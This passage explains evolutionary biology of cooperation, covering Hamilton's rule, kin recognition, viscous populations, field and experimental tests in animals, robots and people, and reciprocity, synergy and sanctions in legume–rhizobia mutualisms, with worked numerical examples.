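Better recognition of kin should evolve where simple rules would often lead to mistakes, and Hamilton found some support for this in seabirds. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for two or three days after their own hatch, but drive them away by the end of the first week, when chicks have begun to wander. Sooty terns, which also nest on the ground, learn to recognise their young within four days. Noddies nest in trees, where chicks cannot easily wander, and never learn to recognise their own chicks.

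Animals that stay near their birthplace can also help kin without recognising them. Hamilton called such populations "viscous" and expected altruism to be most common in the most viscous ones. This could apply to microbes and other organisms that are unlikely to recognise relatives.

The third possibility is a gene whose carriers recognise each other. Hamilton suggested in 1964 that a group of linked genes might produce a visible feature, the ability to perceive it in others, and a tendency to help those who have it. Dawkins later imagined the feature as a green beard, and biologists now call such genes greenbeards. Two carriers may be unrelated by descent and still have a relatedness near 1 for the greenbeard gene. The system is vulnerable to mutants that grow the beard but do not help.

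*The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (Kroumi, 2026) describes possible examples in microbes. The gene *FLO1* makes yeast cells stick to one another, preferentially to other carriers. In social amoebae, cooperation depends partly on whether two individuals have compatible versions of a recognition gene. Recognition in such systems can be a matter of degree, so Kroumi built a model in which cooperators are less likely to help those who look different.

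Each individual in the model has a strategy and a set of visible traits, represented by a position on a grid. A cooperator always helps someone at its own position, but the chance of helping falls exponentially with distance. With a discrimination parameter of 0.5, it helps someone two steps away 37 per cent of the time. Offspring normally inherit strategy and appearance, so individuals who look alike tend to have a recent common ancestor and therefore the same strategy. Mutations sometimes change the strategy or move an offspring one step on the grid.

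Without selection, cooperators would make up half the population on average. Kroumi calculated how large b/c must be for weak selection to raise their share above that level. Sharper discrimination always lowers this threshold, and exact matching lowers it the most. Adding dimensions of appearance also lowers it, presumably because unrelated individuals are then less likely to look alike by chance.

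If appearance rarely mutates, nearly everyone looks the same, so appearance is a poor guide to strategy and cooperation needs a much larger benefit. Frequent mutations in appearance bring the required benefit close to its minimum, but frequent mutations in strategy make cooperation harder to maintain.

### Competition among neighbours

Individuals that stay near their birthplace can help their relatives, but they also compete with them for food and breeding sites. Helping one relative survive may therefore come at the expense of another. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, found that these two effects cancel exactly in a simple model.

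In the asexual version of the model, each patch of land has room for N breeding females. An altruist gives up c offspring so that the females on her patch, including herself, can have b more in total. The mothers then die. Each offspring stays on the patch with probability s or moves to a distant one, and the offspring on each patch compete for its N places. Let R be a mother's average relatedness to the offspring born on her patch, including her own. The effect of an altruistic act on her inclusive fitness is

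−c + bR − s²(b − c)R.

The first two terms are the usual cost and benefit, and the third is the loss from competition. The act produces b − c more offspring overall, and a fraction s of them stay and displace others. A fraction s of those they displace were born on the same patch and have average relatedness R to the altruist.

To find R, pick two offspring from the same patch. They have the same mother with probability 1/N. Otherwise they are related only if both mothers were born on the patch, which has probability s². This gives

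R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N)s²R.

Suppose N = 4, s = 0.9, b = 3 and c = 1. Then R is about 0.64, higher than for full siblings in an ordinary sexual population, and bR − c is 0.91. But competition subtracts 1.03, so the total effect is −0.12 and the altruistic act does not spread. Combining the two formulas shows that the total is positive only if b/N is greater than c, whatever the value of s. Since b/N is the altruist's own share of the benefit, help can spread only if the helper's share exceeds c, just as in a population where everybody disperses. Taylor obtained the same condition for sexual species.

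The result is consistent with Hamilton's rule, because the calculation applies inclusive fitness and also counts the displaced relatives. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) shows that the simple form rb > c also gives the right answer if relatedness is measured against local competitors rather than the whole population. Dawkins had made a similar point about isolated towns. People in a town may be as closely related as siblings, but if they compete only with one another, their common ancestry gives them no more reason to be altruistic than the 99 per cent of genes all humans share.

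The cancellation depends on the life cycle. Taylor noted that if the young help one another just before they disperse, the condition is still b/N > c, but the benefit is shared among many more individuals, so an altruist's own share can be much less than the cost. Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011) argue in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited* that competition and altruism do not exactly cancel even in the basic model.

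In *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, Kanwal and Gardner (2022) dropped the assumption that all animals disperse with the same probability. If animals can respond to crowding, selection favours leaving crowded patches more often. Every patch then keeps the same number of young, and any extra young that survive because of altruism move away instead of displacing relatives.

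If each patch has four breeders and half of the animals that disperse die on the way, Kanwal and Gardner's formula predicts that altruism among the young will spread if its cost is less than 43 per cent of its benefit. With a fixed dispersal rate, the limit is 25 per cent. In the running example, the cost is one third of the benefit, which falls between these limits. Kanwal and Gardner also simulated 25 large populations for 20,000 generations. Altruism had the greatest potential to evolve in the populations that dispersed least, as Hamilton had expected in 1964.

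## Tests of Hamilton's rule in animals, robots and people

To test Hamilton's rule in a wild population, biologists need separate estimates of r, b and c, with b and c in units of offspring. Genetic markers make relatedness fairly easy to measure. Bourke (2014) points out in *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution* that the other two terms are harder, because each compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The benefit is the number of offspring a recipient has with help, minus the number it would have had without. The cost is the number a helper would have had if it had not helped, minus the number it does have. An animal cannot both help and not help, so biologists have to estimate the missing number from other animals.

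The cost is usually the hardest to estimate, because helpers and non-helpers differ in other ways. Long-tailed tits are small birds, some of which help to feed the chicks at another pair's nest. *Ecological and demographic drivers of kin‐directed cooperation in a social bird* (2025) reports that helping lowers a bird's survival after accounting for its condition. Helpers still survive to the next year more often than other birds do, because only birds in good condition become helpers.

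*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (2014) puts the loss at 23 percentage points and estimates the other terms as well. It counts male recruits, young males that survive and join the local population:

| Effect of one helper | Change in male recruits | Helper's relatedness to them | Weighted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the brood it feeds | +0.292 | 0.16 | +0.047 |
| On the father's later broods | +0.013 | 0.10 | +0.001 |
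| On its own later broods | −0.060 | 0.48 | −0.029 |

A helper raises each chick's chance of joining the population by about 6 percentage points, and the average brood has 4.7 male chicks, so the brood gains 0.29 male recruits. The helper loses 0.06 male recruits, which is its 23-point loss of survival multiplied by 0.26, the chance that a surviving male produces a male recruit the following year. The helper's own young also carry a weight below 1, because the calculation compares its relatedness to different sets of young. The total is about +0.02, so the rule favours helping. The survival cost is hard to estimate, but the rule would still favour helping if that cost were as high as 38 points.

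Some studies lack data on one of the terms in Hamilton's rule. *Reproductive options in cooperatively breeding golden jackals (Canis aureus)*, for example, has no field estimate of how well a helper would do if it bred on the dominant pair's territory.

### Squirrels and turkeys

Helpers that live in groups may benefit from a larger group even if they help non-relatives, which makes the cost of helping harder to isolate. *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) avoided this problem by studying an animal that rarely interacts with others. Red squirrels in Yukon, Canada, defend individual territories all year. Of 54,785 recorded behaviours, only 307 were physical interactions between adults (not counting mating and family contacts), and all of those were chases. In 19 years and 2,230 litters, the researchers found five cases of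 a female adopting another female's pup and nursing it until weaning.

An orphan dies unless a female adopts it, so the benefit is its chance of surviving to the next spring in its new litter. The cost is the fall in survival among the female's own pups, about 3.5 percentage points each. Since a mother's relatedness to her pups is 1/2, a female with two pups loses 2 × 0.035 × 1/2, or 0.035. An orphan she adopts has a 28 per cent chance of surviving. If its relatedness to her is 1/8, she gains 0.28 × 1/8, which is also 0.035. The table gives Gorrell and colleagues' results for the five adoptions and for the only two cases in which a nursing relative lived nearby but did not adopt.

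| Female's own litter | Relatedness to orphan | rb − c | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.0441 | Yes |
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.0882 | Yes |
| 2 (two cases) | 1/8 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.0079 | Yes |
| 3 (two cases) | 1/8 | −0.0217 | No |

The sign is right in all seven cases, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the females had just lost their own litters, so the cost term in Hamilton's rule was zero and any relatedness would have satisfied it. By the same calculations, both would have gained more by adopting two pups. More pups were probably available, but each female took only one. In two other cases the margin is far smaller than any plausible error in the estimates.

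Relatedness is also uncertain, because in most cases Gorrell and colleagues knew only the mothers' side of the pedigree. If the females that did not adopt were also related to the orphans through males, their true relatedness could have been above 0.21, and adoption would then have satisfied Hamilton's rule.

The evidence that squirrels adopt only kin is stronger. Each orphan had between two and four nursing females nearby, only one of them a relative, and the probability that all five adopters would be relatives by chance was 1 per cent. In another 27 litters whose mother died, the only nursing females nearby were unrelated, and none of them adopted.

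Adoption is not always altruistic. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos* reports that 3 per cent of young changed mothers. The females were not close relatives and adoption did not improve the young's survival, so the most likely explanation is that mothers failed to recognise their own offspring. Squirrels may not recognise individual pups either, since foster pups in earlier experiments grew as fast as the female's own. Gorrell and colleagues suggest that a female instead recognises the orphan's mother as a relative while the mother is still alive.

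Wild turkeys became a textbook example of kin selection before anyone had measured how closely the birds were related. Males court females in groups, and in the 1970s biologists assumed that the males in each group were brothers. Balph, Innis and Balph objected in 1980 that nobody knew whether the males were related, and showed that, given the reported number and size of the groups, they could hardly have consisted only of brothers.

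In *Kin selection and cooperative courtship in wild turkeys*, Krakauer (2005) tested Hamilton's rule with genetic measures of relatedness and paternity. Subordinate males fathered no young, but the extra young their relatives fathered, weighted by relatedness, more than made up for the young they gave up by helping.

In Bourke's summary of the study, a male that doesn't help displays alone. However, solitary males may not show how well partnered males would do without each other. If subordinates are weaker than solitary males, the comparison overstates what they give up by helping, which makes the test stricter. If dominant males are stronger than solitary ones, it overstates the benefit of the help, which makes the test too lenient.

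Female turkeys do not favour kin in the same way. *Role of kinship in sociality of female eastern wild turkeys* (2025) reports that 94 per cent of contacts were between unrelated females and that 60 per cent of the females with relatives in their winter flock joined a social group without them.

### Twelve field studies

Bourke found 12 studies of natural populations that estimated r, b and c or gave enough data to estimate them. Most were about bees, wasps and birds. In ten of the studies, the helpers had fewer offspring than if they had not helped, so their behaviour was altruistic. Helping satisfied Hamilton's rule in five of these ten, and in another three it did so only in some years or group sizes. Helping made no difference to inclusive fitness in one of the remaining two studies and reduced it in the other.

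The mixed cases are informative because r stayed much the same while b or c changed. In one species of carpenter bee, some females guard a shared nest instead of nesting alone. Guarding satisfied Hamilton's rule in 1986 but not in 1987, when few outsiders tried to take over nests and a female nesting alone could expect to do better. In the paper wasp *Polistes annularis*, joining another female's nest did not satisfy the rule in 1977, a drought year. In 1978 it did so in groups of two or three but not in larger ones. Bourke suggests that such changes could explain why social and solitary individuals coexist in the same population.

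Hamilton's rule clearly failed in one test, on the sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum*, whose workers would have done better to nest alone. The researchers who studied it suggested that queens manipulate workers into helping. Bourke accepts this as a possible explanation for that species but not as a general one for social insects.

The count could be too favourable to the rule. Biologists tend to study populations in which helping is already common, and a behaviour that selection opposed would probably not have become common. A team that finds rb below c may also suspect that it has missed some benefit and delay publication while it looks for one. Bourke did not try to measure this bias, and the survey was not exhaustive. Still, half of the ten studies of altruism reported at least some conditions in which rb did not exceed c, so unfavourable results do get published. Bourke acknowledges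 that nobody had shown in bees and wasps that helping becomes more common when rb exceeds c and less common when it does not.

Missing a benefit to the helper can make a behaviour look altruistic when it is not. A paper wasp that joins another's nest may later inherit it, and in some populations this benefit is large enough that joining is not altruistic. Helpers may also receive help in return years later. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (2025) points out that a preference for relatives is much easier to detect than reciprocal help over a lifetime, which requires many more observations. Field studies may therefore overestimate c, the cost of helping, and overstate the role of kinship.

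Comparisons between species do not require measuring b and c, but they cannot test the threshold. Green, Freckleton and Hatchwell (2016) compared helpers' work in 36 bird species in *Variation in helper effort among cooperatively breeding bird species is consistent with Hamilton's rule*. They expected helpers to work harder where they were more closely related to the young, other things being equal.

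### Robots that evolve

Experimenters can set all three terms of Hamilton's rule if the organisms are artificial. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated small wheeled robots that searched for food items and pushed them to a white wall. For each item it delivered, a robot could keep a reward of c or give it up so that the seven others in its group could divide a reward of b. Each robot's 33 genes set the connections in a small neural network that steered the wheels and determined whether the robot shared.

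Each population consisted of 200 groups of eight robots. Robots passed on their genes in proportion to the rewards they kept plus those they received from others. Waibel and colleagues call this total inclusive fitness, but in Hamilton's terms it is ordinary fitness, since it includes help received and leaves out a robot's effects on its relatives. The difference matters because rewarding robots directly for helping relatives would have built Hamilton's rule into the experiment.

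They controlled relatedness by cloning. For instance, in a group with seven copies of one robot and one copy of another, a randomly chosen pair is identical three quarters of the time, so r is 0.75. They combined five values of r, from 0 to 1, with five values of c/b, from 0.01 to 1, and let 20 populations evolve for 500 generations under each combination.

The robots began with random genes and at first shared about half of their food. Sharing rose to a high level in every treatment where r was greater than c/b and fell to a low level wherever r was smaller. Because r increased in steps of about a quarter, these results alone locate the threshold only roughly.

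The treatments in which r equalled c/b locate the threshold more precisely. Selection should then neither favour nor oppose sharing, so each population should drift. The average level of sharing indeed stayed close to a half, and the populations differed from one another over ten times as much as in the other treatments.

Because the rewards were additive, the mathematics already implied a threshold at r = c/b. The experiment showed that the rule holds despite complications that many derivations leave out. In at least 40 per cent of cases, a mutation changed a robot's foraging success by more than a quarter. In nearly 60 per cent of cases, the effect of a mutation also depended on the robot's other genes.

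But a shared item was always worth the same, however many robots in the group shared. Waibel and colleagues note that this is often untrue in nature. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* shows that when the value varies with the number of sharers, the cost found by experiment can differ from the cost in the regression form of the rule.

### Pain and money

Experimenters cannot ethically alter how many children people have, so they use other costs and benefits. Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, asked volunteers to sit against a wall without a chair for as long as they could bear. The position becomes much more painful after about 100 seconds. The longer they held it, the more money went to a person named in advance: the volunteer, a parent or sibling, a more distant relative such as an aunt, or a cousin. In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40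 pence for every 20 seconds.

On the whole, the students endured more for closer relatives. However, they did not clearly distinguish between cousins and relatives with r = 1/4, and the men held out longer for cousins than for the closer relatives. A second experiment, with 40 students in London, added a best friend and a children's charity as recipients and again found that effort rose with relatedness. A third experiment, among Zulu people in South Africa, used a tripwire and stopwatch instead of the infrared timer and also found a preference for closer kin.

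These experiments show that people will suffer more for closer relatives, but don't test the threshold in Hamilton's rule. Every extra second increased both the volunteer's pain and the relative's payment, so the experiments couldn't measure the most pain a volunteer would accept for a fixed benefit.

In *Hamilton's rule in economic decision-making*, Levy and Lo (2022) asked people the most they would pay for a particular relative, or a randomly chosen student, to receive $50. If money stands in for fitness, the rule predicts maximum payments of $50 for an identical twin, $25 for a full sibling, $12.50 for a half-sibling, $6.25 for a cousin and nothing for a stranger.

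To encourage honest answers, a computer drew a random price after each person had named a maximum. If the price was lower than the maximum, the person paid the price and the relative received $50. Otherwise nothing happened. If giving your sister $50 is worth $25 to you, your best answer is $25. If you say $35 and the price is $30, you pay more than the gift is worth to you. If you say $15 and the price is $20, you miss a deal you wanted.

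Levy and Lo recruited 256 people, 85 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 171 at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where the gift was 100 shekels, or about $28. They analysed only the 151 who correctly answered a practice question and a final test of attention and rationality. For most kinds of relative, the average answers were close to the predictions, with an R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. The exception was identical twins, for whom people offered more than for anyone else but much less than the full value of the gift.

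Individual answers fitted the rule less well. Relatedness explained only 31 per cent of the variation between them, and adding age, sex, years of living together and favouritism raised this to 35 per cent. The slope was also too shallow, since people offered an extra 65 per cent of the gift for each unit of relatedness, whereas the rule predicts 100 per cent. On this estimate, people would offer about $16 more for a sibling than for a stranger, rather than the predicted $25. The experiment is good evidence that willingness to pay rises with relatedness, but weaker evidence that it equals rb.

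The exact prediction also assumes that a dollar adds as much to the recipient's fitness as it takes from the giver's. Levy and Lo argue that small sums have roughly proportional effects on fitness and that differences between people should average out. But *The amplifying role of need in giving decisions* shows that when b and c are amounts of money or food, the rule must also include the recipient's need relative to the giver's. If a dollar matters twice as much to your sister as to you, the rule predicts that you would pay up to $50, rather than $25, for her to receive $50. A close match to rb could therefore be partly a coincidence, especially since half of the gift is an obvious round figure to offer for a sibling.

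Emotional closeness, rather than shared genes, might explain the results. People with several siblings offered more for their favourite than for their least favourite, a difference of about 8 per cent of the gift. Years of living together had no clear effect, and relatedness still mattered when Levy and Lo controlled for both closeness and time lived together. They did not compare friends with strangers, which would have shown how much closeness matters without kinship.

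Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, studied how far people travel to see relatives. Emotional closeness fully accounted for the effect of relatedness among more distant kin, but people travelled further to see parents, children and siblings than closeness could explain. Selection may also lead people to favour kin by making them feel close to them, much as it leads birds to feed their chicks by making them feed whatever squawks in the nest. In that case closeness complements the evolutionary explanation, although experiments like these cannot show that the feeling evolved for that purpose.

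People may also help relatives because they expect something back. Levy and Lo made participants sign a promise not to ask for a share of the money, and did not let recipients take part as subjects, but they could not rule out that a grateful brother might return the favour in some other way.

Other people's approval may matter too. *Socially Enforced Nepotism* presents a model in which members of a group reward one another for generosity to their shared relatives. Generosity can then evolve well beyond what relatedness alone would support, so even an evolved preference for kin need not follow rb exactly.

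Levy and Lo also asked a hypothetical question about risking one's life. J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have said that he would not lay down his life for one brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins. In Levy and Lo's version, a relative will certainly die unless you act, and acting will save them but may kill you. According to the rule, the highest risk of death you should accept is r.

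People's answers again rose with relatedness, but most were higher than Hamilton's rule predicts. The fitted line implies that they would accept a 34 per cent chance of death to save a random student and a 75 per cent chance to save a sibling, while the rule predicts 0 and 50 per cent. Relatedness explained only a quarter of the variation between individual answers. Levy and Lo attribute the excess to cheap talk, since nobody had to take the risk. Madsen and colleagues had designed their experiments around a real physical sacrifice because earlier work had relied on hypothetical or negligible ones.

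## Rewards to cooperators in Hamilton's rule

The c in Hamilton's rule is a net cost, the lifetime fitness a helper loses by helping minus any it gains in return. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping does not spread between half-siblings (r = 0.25) because rb is only 0.75. If each act also brings the helper an expected return of 0.3, the net cost drops to 0.7 and helping spreads.

Any return above 0.25 is enough for half-siblings. If the return exceeds 1, the helper gains overall, and helping spreads even among strangers. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, call this mutual benefit rather than altruism. They also do not count every useful side effect as cooperation. An elephant's dung feeds beetles, for example, but that benefit is not why selection favoured producing it.

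Whether a return is large enough to favour helping depends on who provides it. If the half-sibling gives back 0.3 at a cost of 0.3 to itself, its benefit falls to 2.7 and rb to 0.675, which is less than the helper's net cost of 0.7. When the recipient bears the full cost of the return, the return must exceed 1/3 to satisfy Hamilton's rule.

The help must also cause the return. A bird that helps at a nest may later get help from relatives that carry the same genes for helping. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, warn against treating this later help as a result of the bird's own help. For half-siblings, that mistake would make the total benefit appear to be 1.5 instead of 0.75, and the rule would wrongly predict that helping spreads.

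### Rewards that need two cooperators

Some rewards arise only if the partner cooperates too. Fletcher and Zwick (2006), in *Unifying the Theories of Inclusive Fitness and Reciprocal Altruism*, give the examples of hunters that together bring home more than they could alone, and of sperm that reach the egg faster by swimming together. Let d be what this synergy adds to each player's payoff. With d = 0.5, the payoffs to the player on the left are:

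| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c + d = 2.5 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 3 | 0 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation cannot spread among strangers. Among relatives, the chances of meeting a cooperator are the same as in the derivation of Hamilton's rule, where p is the cooperators' share of the population. The average payoffs are now:

- cooperator: (b + d)[r + (1 − r)p] − c
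- defector: b(1 − r)p

Cooperators do better when

rb + [r + (1 − r)p]d > c.

David Queller published a general form of this condition in 1985. The expression in brackets is the chance that a cooperator's partner also cooperates, in which case the cooperator receives d. Unlike r, this chance rises as cooperation becomes more common.

For half-siblings with d = 0.5, the condition holds only if p is above 1/3. When 10 per cent of the population cooperate, cooperators earn 0.14 on average and defectors 0.23. When half cooperate, cooperators earn 1.19 and defectors 1.13. Cooperation is therefore hard to establish but easy to maintain once it is common, as in the stag hunt. A rare cooperator among defectors receives d only a quarter of the time, so cooperation can spread from very low numbers only if d is greater than 1. If d is below 0.25, cooperation declines even when it is almost universal.

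Synergy can also be negative, and can then favour whichever type is rarer, as in the hawk-dove game. Fletcher and Zwick noticed that the best-known prisoner's dilemma has negative synergy. In that game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. Compared with mutual defection, a lone cooperator therefore loses 1 and gives its partner 4. If these effects added up, two cooperators would get 4 each instead of 3.

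Alan Grafen replied to Queller that if genes have small effects, fitness becomes additive again and Hamilton's rule holds in its original form. Wild and West use a similar assumption, weak selection, in a model of whether cooperation will be more common than defection in the long run. They divide the synergy equally between helper and recipient. Apart from terms for local competition, cooperation is then the more common if

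r(b + d/2) > c − d/2.

This is Queller's rule with p set to 1/2. It holds for half-siblings with d = 0.5, since 0.81 exceeds 0.75, but it doesn't show that cooperation declines whenever cooperators make up less than a third of the population. Fletcher and Zwick add that synergy in nature may be too strong to ignore.

### Repeated encounters

The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that costly help can evolve between strangers if the recipient later returns it. In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and Hamilton analysed this idea as a repeated game. Suppose two strangers play the donation game, and after each round they play another with probability w. They then play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

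Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the partner did in the round before. Anatol Rapoport had entered it in Axelrod's computer tournaments, where it was the most successful strategy. Against a player who always defects, it gives help once and then stops. With w = 0.9, or ten rounds on average, the total payoffs are:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
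|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (b − c)/(1 − w) = 20 | −c = −1 |
| Always defect | b = 3 | 0 |

In a population of tit-for-tat players, a rare defector earns b and everyone else earns (b − c)/(1 − w). Defectors therefore cannot invade if

wb > c.

A helper loses c now and gains b in the next round, if there is one. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round therefore has to be above a third for the helper to gain on average.

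The condition has the same form as rb > c, with w in place of r. In Hamilton's rule the benefit goes to a relative, but here it returns to the helper. The net cost of helping a tit-for-tat player is therefore c − wb, which is negative whenever the condition holds.

The two conditions also differ in what they guarantee. When rb exceeds c, cooperators increase from any starting share. When wb exceeds c, tit-for-tat can resist defectors once it is common, but it spreads only if its share is above

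c(1 − w)/[w(b − c)].

With w = 0.9 this threshold is 1/18, or about 6 per cent, and with w = 0.5 it is 1/2. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that kinship could get reciprocity started. If w = 0.9 and everyone plays with a first cousin, a rare tit-for-tat player has a one in eight chance of meeting another. It earns 1.6 on average, while defectors earn almost nothing. A single round with a cousin would not be enough, since rb would be only 0.375, which is less than c.

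Tit-for-tat is not fully stable even when it is common. Players who always cooperate do just as well when there are no defectors, so they can become more common by chance, as mice can among retaliators, and defectors can then return. Mistakes also weaken tit-for-tat, because one accidental defection between two players using it sets off a long series of retaliations.

Biologists have often doubted that reciprocity is common in nature, partly because many animals seldom meet the same partner again. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* offers recent evidence of reciprocity in superb starlings, which help to raise one another's young. The help a bird had received from a particular group member predicted how much it helped that member, while the total help it had received from the group had no clear effect. This pattern fits direct reciprocity better than a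 general tendency to help after being helped.

### One explanation or two

Fletcher and Zwick argue that kinship and reciprocity both work by directing help towards helpers. Suppose half of a population plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and each player has one randomly chosen partner for ten rounds. Everyone is equally likely to meet a tit-for-tat player, so relatedness is zero. But a tit-for-tat player receives help 5 times on average, and a defector only 0.5 times.

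Tit-for-tat players give help 5.5 times on average, while defectors never do. In the version of the rule that Fletcher and Zwick use, r is the difference between the two strategies in help received, divided by the difference in help given. This is 4.5/5.5, or 0.82. Multiplying r by b gives 2.5, well above the cost of 1. If only 1/18 of the population plays tit-for-tat, r is 1/3 and rb equals the cost, as in the calculation for the repeated game.

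Repetition can also be treated as synergy if the whole relationship is counted as one game. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 from their ten rounds, whereas a single round of mutual cooperation would earn them 2. In this case d is 18, and Queller's rule with r = 0 becomes 18p > 1, which again gives a threshold of 1/18. An observer who watches every round would see conditional behaviour, while one who sees only the final number of offspring would see strong synergy.

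Fletcher and Zwick applied the same method to two species that help each other, where genetic relatedness cannot explain the cooperation. In one simulation, an act of help by species 1 lowers the helper's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by only 1.5, while help by species 2 lowers the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raises the partner's by 5. Each pair meets for four rounds. Tit-for-tat declines at first in species 1 but spreads in species 2. Once it makes up more than two ninths of species 2, it becomes advantageous in species 1 as well, and it eventually takes over both. The usual reading of Hamilton's rule, in which b is the benefit that the helper gives, would not predict this for species 1, because the b that matters is the benefit that helpers receive.

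West and colleagues accept that many mechanisms can make cooperation spread but sort them by who benefits. Reciprocity brings a direct benefit, which raises the helper's own number of offspring, while kinship brings an indirect one, which raises the reproduction of others that carry the gene for helping. On this view, Trivers's term "reciprocal altruism" is misleading, because an animal that gets back more than it gives is not an altruist.

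Fletcher and Zwick call tit-for-tat altruistic because it never earns more than its partner. West and colleagues instead count costs and benefits over the helper's lifetime. By that standard, a tit-for-tat player among other tit-for-tat players acts in its own interest, since it earns 20 and would earn only 3 by defecting.

The two accounts agree about which strategies spread in these models. Fletcher and Zwick's is more general because it covers help between species, but the distinction between direct and indirect benefits makes it easier to predict what happens when conditions change. Only reciprocal help loses its advantage if partners stop meeting again, and only help for kin loses it if relatives disperse and strangers take their place.

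### Peas and their bacteria

A partner can reward cooperation without copying the other's last move. It can avoid poor cooperators from the start, which biologists call partner choice, or give them less once the relationship has begun, which they call sanctions. Legumes and their root bacteria are among the best-studied examples. The plant grows nodules, small lumps on its roots where bacteria called rhizobia turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. This takes a lot of energy, and the plant supplies the bacteria with carbon. A bacterium that converted less nitrogen but received as much carbon would have more energy left for reproducing.

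Cheats are more likely to appear among the bacteria than among the plants. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* explains that the bacteria can divide within hours, while a plant generation takes months or years. Bacteria that fix no nitrogen can also acquire the genes for the chemical signal that admits them to a root. Peas can't choose partners based on the nitrogen they fix, because a nodule forms before the bacteria inside start to fix any, so the plants have to rely on sanctions.

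Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, tested these sanctions with three almost identical strains of bacteria. One fixed nitrogen at the normal rate, one at about 67 per cent of that rate and one at about 43 per cent. The researchers gave each pea plant one or two strains and, after 28 days, measured the largest nodules, whose size reflects how much carbon the plant supplies.

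The 67 per cent strain had smaller nodules when it shared a plant with the normal strain than when it was alone, but sharing with the 43 per cent strain made no clear difference. The 43 per cent strain had smaller nodules when it shared with either of the others. The normal strain's nodules were about the same size in every case. The penalty therefore depends on which other bacteria are present, not on a fixed standard.

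Underwood and Poole also divided the roots of single plants between two pots, with the normal strain in one and the 43 per cent strain in the other. The weaker strain's nodules were as small as when both strains grew in both pots, so the plant must compare nodules across its whole root system. But the weaker strain's nodules were larger when it occupied more of a plant's nodules, and nearly as large as the normal strain's when it occupied almost all of them. A plant that depends mostly on poor nodules needs them too much to starve them. Sanctions are therefore weakest where cheats are most common. This makes cooperation easier to maintain than to restore, as synergy does, and may help to explain why poor strains persist in the wild.

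Small nodules are only indirect evidence that cheats leave fewer descendants. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) counted the bacteria inside the nodules. A pea nodule contains swollen cells that fix nitrogen and can never live freely again, and unspecialised cells that can presumably return to the soil and reproduce. After 28 days, sanctions had reduced the number of nitrogen-fixing cells but not the number of unspecialised cells, although the unspecialised cells were smaller. The evidence for a reproductive penalty comes from earlier work, in which the number of living bacteria in sanctioned nodules had collapsed by day 56.

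The nitrogen-fixing cells leave no descendants, so they cannot gain directly from the plant's carbon. Their work benefits the unspecialised cells in the same nodule, which usually belong to the same strain. The reward is therefore a direct benefit to the strain but an indirect benefit to the individual nitrogen-fixing cell. This means that the effectiveness of sanctions can depend on relatedness within the nodule. Underwood and colleagues found that peas treated the two strains in a mixed nodule alike, even when one fixed no nitrogen. The whole nodule received an intermediate penalty, so the cheating strain gained from the other strain's work, and the other strain was penalised for the cheating.

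The plant benefits from imposing sanctions, because it can give the carbon it withholds from a poor nodule to better ones. Enforcement among equals is harder to explain, because it is itself a form of costly help. Suppose members of a group can fine a defector 2 at a cost of 0.5 to themselves. Defecting saves only 1, so a single fine makes it unprofitable. But a cooperator who leaves the fining to others saves 0.5 and still lives in a group without defectors.

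Kinship can give individuals a reason to reward cooperators. In the model in *Socially Enforced Nepotism*, for example, those who give the rewards have a genetic stake in the help that cooperators provide.

### Nowak's five rules

In 2006 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak proposed five mechanisms by which cooperation can evolve, each with a simple condition on the ratio of b to c. With b = 3 and c = 1 they give:

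| Mechanism | Condition | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | rb > c | relatedness above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | wb > c | chance of another round above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | qb > c | chance of knowing a partner's reputation above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | fewer than 3 neighbours each |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | maximum group size less than twice the number of groups |

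Indirect reciprocity applies to partners who may never meet again, because the return for helping comes from third parties. Cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and they know a partner's reputation with probability q. In a population of such cooperators, each earns b − c, while a rare defector receives help only when its reputation is unknown and earns (1 − q)b. Defectors cannot invade if qb is greater than c.

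In network reciprocity, individuals interact only with their k neighbours, and cooperators can survive in clusters. The condition for network reciprocity holds if neighbours compete to fill the site of an individual that has died, but not if an individual reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. In group selection, the population is divided into m groups. A group that reaches its maximum size, n, can split in two, and another group then dies out. Groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. The condition for group selection assumes that selection is weak and that groups rarely split.

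The similar form of the five rules makes very different mechanisms easy to compare, but it is misleading because the rules guarantee different things. When the conditions for kin selection, network reciprocity or group selection hold, cooperators do better than defectors, however common cooperators are. The conditions for direct and indirect reciprocity guarantee only that a population of cooperators can resist a few defectors.

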